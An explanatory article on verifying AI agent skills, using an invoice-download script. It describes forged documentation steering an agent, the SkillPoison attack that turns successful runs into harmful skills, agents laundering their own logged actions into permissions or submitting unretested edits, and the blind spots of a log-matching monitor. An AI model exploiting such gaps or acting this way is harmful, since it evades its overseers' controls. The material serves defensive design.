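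If a forged page gave the address of an attacker's server, and that server passed on the real invoices, both probabilities would be close to 1, so the odds would hardly change however often the script ran.

Tests can catch a script exceeding its permissions, but a sandbox stops it from doing so. A script that accessed only its own folder in 300 tests might still try to access another on the next run. Testing is more useful for finding which permissions the script needs, so that the host can refuse the rest.

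### What 300 passes establish

Suppose the script fails on any given task with probability p, and the tests are independent. The chance that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. The rule is a good approximation for more than 30 cases.

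If a script passes 300 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. A script with a failure rate of 1% or higher would pass all 300 tests less than 5% of the time. After 12 monthly runs without a failure, the bound is 22%. At one run a month, 300 runs would take 25 years, so a user who wants the 1% bound has to test the script deliberately.

Some faults, such as mishandling an expired token, affect a whole run, so the invoices downloaded in one run are not independent tests for them. At 40 invoices a month, the script downloads 480 in a year, but counting invoices instead of runs would overstate how many times it had been tested for such faults.

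In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) set out strict conditions for such calculations. Somebody must notice every failure, the failure probability must stay constant, and nothing left over from one run may affect the next. Future inputs must also have exactly the same distribution as the tested ones.

The condition on inputs matters for the invoice script. Suppose the billing service returns at most 50 invoices at a time, and the script fetches only the first batch. If every test has about 40 invoices, the script passes all 300 tests, but it misses 10 invoices in a month with 60. The 1% bound was correct for months like those in the tests, but the script fails in every month with more than 50.

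Ladkin and Littlewood give a similar example, in which a particular combination of inputs switches critical software into a maintenance mode. The operating history doesn't contain that combination, because maintenance is not normal use. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces it, the software will fail despite its clean record. In another case, a program soon stopped working properly when assessors jammed the GPS signal, although its developer had been sure that it did not depend on GPS.

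### Rare conditions and chosen ones

If a condition occurs in one task in 10,000, the chance that at least one of 300 tests includes it is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰ ≈ 3%

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli use the same formula for the chance that a program fails at least once in n inputs. A 95% chance of meeting the condition would take about 30,000 tests, which is also the number of failure-free uses that Ladkin and Littlewood require for a failure rate below 1 in 10,000.

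An attacker can choose the condition so that tests are unlikely to trigger it. If the quickstart page's sample code misbehaved only for one eight-digit invoice number, 300 tests with random eight-digit numbers would have about a 3-in-a-million chance of including it. Reading the code would work better here, because a check for one specific invoice number looks odd in a short script.

When a skill fails to check signatures, its code contains no suspicious line for a reviewer to find, and the flaw goes unnoticed until someone alters an invoice, which an attacker can do at any time. One test with a deliberately altered PDF would expose the flaw, if the tester knows that the invoices are signed.

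### When nobody checks the side effects

The 3/n rule assumes that somebody notices every failure. Suppose the checks catch only a fraction d of failures. The chance of an observed failure in each run is then d × p, and the bound becomes:

p ≈ 3/(n × d)

If the checks catch one failure in ten, 300 apparently clean runs support an upper bound of only about 10% on the failure rate. If the checks catch none, the runs give no bound at all. For example, a user who checks only that the PDFs have arrived would never notice a stolen token, so the runs give no bound on how often the skill steals one.

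Medical researchers have the same problem with reports that a drug caused no harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining clinical studies, advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long.

Frequent use is also a poor measure of quality. Li describes a benchmark, Skillflow-Bench, whose results show that agents can use skills often without benefiting much from them.

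An agent may treat its own past actions as permission. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026), researchers had a model keep a memory of who had authorised what. Over three rounds, they added log lines about the agent's own actions to the history the model read. The model created 171 permission records that cited only those lines, compared with 4 in a control with neutral text.

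These false records raised the rate of unauthorised actions by less than three percentage points, but lowered the rate of legitimate actions by 14.3 points. Adding the lines once had no effect, and the drop in legitimate actions built up over the rounds. A log entry that export_invoices.py ran in March should therefore stay separate from any record that somebody allowed it to run.

### Tests by the agent that wrote the skill

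Agents often test their own code. If the quickstart page misled the agent about what the script should do, the agent will probably write tests that check for the same wrong behaviour. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) explains that such tests confirm what the model expected, which may differ from what the task requires.

Konstantinou (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had language models write tests after they had produced faulty code. These tests had a fault-detection rate of 14%, significantly lower than that of tests the models wrote independently of the code.

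*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 programs that agents submitted as finished but that failed an independent benchmark. In 71 cases (28.5%), the program and the calculations used to check it shared an error or an untested assumption. The sample includes only failed programs, so this figure is not an estimate of how common the problem is among all self-tested programs.

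Adding more tests may not help. *VerifierBench* (2026) examined programs that agents wrote to check other agents' work. Some of these checkers imposed conditions that the task did not require. In eight of 16 cases, the agent had tested its checker only with solutions that already met the unnecessary condition. One checker rejected software repairs that changed a certain kind of file, and the agent had never tested it on such a repair. More tests of the same kind would have missed the fault.

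An agent's tests can also miss a fault when the tests and code share no misunderstanding. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), an agent wrote correct code for a document service that kept each user's place in a long list, but its tests never checked that the saved place belonged to the right user. The researchers then planted a fault that tied the saved place to a login session instead of a user. The faulty version passed every test the agent had written, but an independent verifier caught it. The study suggests that its precise specifications may have prevented the code and tests from sharing a misreading. A short quickstart page gives an agent less protection against such misreadings.

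*OpenSkill* (2026) separates testing a skill from writing it. Its verifier is a model in a fresh session that cannot see the conversation, reasoning or code behind the skill. It judges the skill's output files using facts from a separate web search. However, to avoid finding the same facts twice, the system puts the first 4,000 characters of the skill writer's background document into the prompt for the verifier's search. If that document were a forged quickstart page, its author could try to influence the search.

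OpenSkill also limits each test suite to 60 tests. Even if these were independent samples of future tasks, passing all 60 would show only that the failure rate is probably below about 5%.

Using a different model to write the tests would not be enough if it read the same page. Butler and Finelli found no sound basis for assuming that separately written programs fail independently. If two models learn about the billing service from a page that never mentions signatures, both may leave out the signature check. For the invoice script, the tester should work from the company's contract or the billing service's signed documentation, and should not see the quickstart page.

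### Harmful skills from successful tasks

Zhang and colleagues' SkillPoison attack exploits systems that learn only from verified successes. It uses an action that is correct in some circumstances but harmful in others. The attacker selects records of tasks in which the action helped, and the system turns them into a skill that recommends the action too widely.

For example, a practice server might issue unsigned invoices, so skipping the signature check is correct there. Even if fifteen practice runs all pass their tests and are recorded accurately, a skill formed from them could keep the shortcut but lose the condition that it applies only to the practice server.

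The attacker in the experiment could choose which records the system used and attach notes to them, but could not change what the agent had done or whether it had succeeded. A model wrote notes crediting the chosen action with each success, and the attacker combined records from several kinds of task so that the action looked generally useful.

The researchers gave 15 successful records each to AutoSkill and Trace2Skill, and tested the resulting skills on three benchmarks:

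| Task | System | Accuracy without → with attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether one sentence implies another | AutoSkill | 94% → 24% | 74% |
| | Trace2Skill | 92% → 13% | 71% |
| Recognising paraphrases | AutoSkill | 80% → 58% | 18% |
| | Trace2Skill | 79% → 4% | 96% |
| Writing data-analysis code | AutoSkill | 54% → 44% | 31% |
| | Trace2Skill | 54% → 36% | 37% |

Attack success is the share of previously correct answers that became wrong and showed the chosen action. The six results range from 17.86% to 95.71%, the figure in the paper's abstract.

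When the researchers removed the notes from the attack on AutoSkill, accuracy returned to 96% on sentence implication and 90% on paraphrases, but on data-analysis code it rose only from 44% to 45%. A system that ignored notes from outsiders would therefore have prevented most of the damage on the two language tasks, but little of it on the coding task.

The researchers tested skills that guided a model's answers, but they did not test the reuse of stored scripts. Still, the results weaken the case for trusting a skill more when it comes from successful work. A success shows that an action suited one task, but the skill also needs to record when the action is unsuitable.

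### Metere's four verification levels

In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Alfredo Metere proposes a label with four verification levels. The level determines when the host must ask for approval before an irreversible action, one the host cannot undo by itself. Sending a token to a server is irreversible, but saving a new PDF can be reversible if the host holds the change until it is confirmed.

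| Level | What the skill needs | Irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing | Each one needs approval |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined it and vouches that its effects stay within its declared capabilities | Declared ones need no further approval |
| Tested | The same, plus a pass in a test with agents that try to cause damage | As for declared, but the host also compares its log with the actual changes and stops the session if they differ |
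| Formal | A machine-checked proof that its behaviour stays within its declared capabilities | As for tested |

No existing tool produces the proof that the formal level requires, and Metere calls this level aspirational. The paper is unclear about how the host handles undeclared actions at the declared and tested levels. In one part the host refuses them, and in another it asks for approval.

A skill gains most of its extra freedom at the declared level, after a person has read it and signed for it. Passing the test adds a safeguard but does not remove any more approval requests. So for export_invoices.py, the reviewer's knowledge of the billing service would matter more than the number of tests.

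The operator sets the level before a session starts, and the host may not raise it until the session ends. The scheme uses fixed levels instead of a continuous score so that an agent cannot argue its way to slightly more permission each time. The agent cannot edit a loaded skill without approval, and an approved edit produces a new skill that needs verification before the next session. If an agent wrote export_invoices.py during a session, it could not load the script as a skill until the host restarted.

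### Matching actions to the log

The test for the tested level compares two lists. D contains the changes the host observes in a chosen set of files or other objects, and S contains the approved actions that the log records as completed. The skill passes if the lists match in operation and target, including repeats:

D = S

If the log lists 40 saved invoices but the folder has 41 new files, something wrote a file without approval. If the folder has 39, the log records a save that did not happen. The comparison can also catch a file saved in the wrong place.

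The comparison does not cover a file's contents, so a forged invoice saved under the expected name would match. It also misses data that a script reads and secretly sends out, because sending a copy leaves the original unchanged. The script export_invoices.py could therefore pass with either of its possible faults, a missing signature check or an attacker's server address. Metere acknowledges both limitations.

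In 27,000 simulated runs, the check raised no false alarms and caught every planted fault. The faults were of the four kinds that the comparison should detect by definition, so the test mainly shows that the software implements the rule correctly.

A further test used 9,724 harmless and hostile messages from ten families of language models. The system with the check and a scanner for leaked data blocked 76.3% of the hostile messages and none of the harmless ones. With a behaviour monitor added, it blocked 80.2% of the hostile messages and 0.6% of the harmless ones. According to the paper, the hostile messages that got through were ones in which the attacking model had failed to produce a real attack.

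Metere's company, Enclawed, develops the software used in these tests. Neither test took real skills through the four levels, so how well the levels separate safe skills from unsafe ones remains unknown.

### Should a good record raise trust?

In other designs, successful reuse does not affect trust. *ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, not yet built, in which anything a model writes starts at the lowest level of authority and only the owner can raise it. The owner can also give standing permission for a regular action, but it applies only if no untrusted content has entered the context in which the agent proposed the action. If the agent had read instructions based on the quickstart page, the user would have to approve every monthly export.

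Jiang, Li and colleagues suggest that a skill could begin with a person approving each action or a sandbox restricting it. After several reliable runs, it could act within preset limits without approval for each step. It would lose this freedom after a single safety violation.

| Design | What can raise trust | Can successful runs do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | The owner's approval | No |
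| PerMIT, by Jiang, Bai and colleagues | Confirmation of the exact text, which creates a trusted copy and leaves the original untrusted | No |
| Louck | Two independent trusted parties, or the user's approval of one action | No |
| Metere | A signer's review, with tests or a proof for higher levels | Only in a formal test before the session |
| Jiang, Li and colleagues | Reliable supervised runs, with a check of where the skill came from | Yes |

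Earned freedom makes sense for accidental faults that occur at a steady rate and that somebody would notice. It is a poor defence against an attacker, who can behave well until supervision ends. For example, an attacker's server could return genuine invoices for six months and start altering them in the seventh.

As a compromise, a skill with a good record could need fewer approvals but would not gain new capabilities. After enough checked runs, export_invoices.py could save files without needing approval each time, because the sandbox still limits it to one folder and one server. The same record would not justify access to the bank, since none of those runs tested what the script would do with that access.

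The rule that one violation ends the freedom has a firmer logical basis, because one confirmed case of a script sending a token to the wrong server proves that the script can do so. Three hundred passes only give a likely upper limit on how often it fails.

### A label record for export_invoices.py

*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) proposes a signed record for each item in an agent's memory, with a content hash, a chain of sources, a signer and an expiry date. A similar record for export_invoices.py would also need its permissions and test results:

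| Field | Before testing | After testing | After an edit | After the page proves forged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content hash | 7c1e… | 7c1e… | b940… | b940… |
| Sources | User's request; quickstart page, version 1 | Unchanged | A forum post added | Quickstart page marked as revoked |
| Permissions | Test folder and practice server | Invoice folder and billing server | Test folder and practice server | None |
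| Tests | None | 300 downloads passed; altered PDF rejected; no other files or servers used | None for this version | Results kept for the investigation |
| Endorser | None | Finance team, for the server address and monthly downloads | None | Approval withdrawn |
| Expiry | End of testing | Six months after approval | End of retesting | Immediate |

The finance team widens the permissions after checking the server address against the contract and reading the test results. Passing the tests does not widen them automatically. The script's sources stay the same, because a test cannot change what the model read when it wrote the script. The downloaded files therefore keep their untrusted label, and pay_invoices.py should still not act on them without a further check.

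Suppose the company then receives 60 invoices in one month and notices that ten are missing. The agent reads a forum post about long invoice lists and adds code that fetches the rest. The new code changes the file's hash, so the approval no longer covers it. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* sets the same condition for safety-critical software, whose past record counts only if the software has stayed exactly the same.

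Agents do not always retest after an edit. In 15 of the 249 failed programs in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, the agent had changed the code after testing and submitted it without checking the new version.

The tester should repeat both the test that prompted the edit and the altered-PDF test, with the bad file among the last ten invoices. The new code might fetch all 60 invoices but check signatures only on the first 50. Meanwhile, the company could go back to the approved version and download the missing invoices by hand.

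The host must compare the recorded hash with the file each time it runs the script, a step that several coding agents skipped for plugins in 2026. The hash does not cover the billing server, which may change its replies. Nor does it cover the libraries the script uses, unless the record includes their versions. The expiry date forces the company to repeat the tests even if the file has not changed.

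For the last column, suppose the company learns that the quickstart page was a forgery after the edited script has passed its tests and received a new approval. The server address was correct, because the finance team had checked it. But the page may have influenced any other line, so the company has to stop running the script.

Hu and colleagues propose a simple way to enforce this. Each source has a counter that starts at zero and rises by one when the owner revokes or corrects the source. Anything made from the source stores the counter's value at the time. For the quickstart page, `export_invoices.py` would have stored 0, and the counter would now be 1. The host would detect the difference the next time it loaded the script, even from an old backup, because it keeps the current counters separately. This avoids relying on someone to find and delete every copy, which left so many skills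 in use after their sources had gone.

If the owner corrects a harmless mistake in a page, a review and new tests may be enough to restore the script. After a forgery, the company also has to investigate what the script has already done. Hu and colleagues leave that investigation as an open problem. The company should replace the billing token and compare the account numbers on past invoices with its supplier records. If the agent writes a new script from the contract and the billing company's signed documentation, that script starts with its own hash and sources, no test results, and access only to the practice server.
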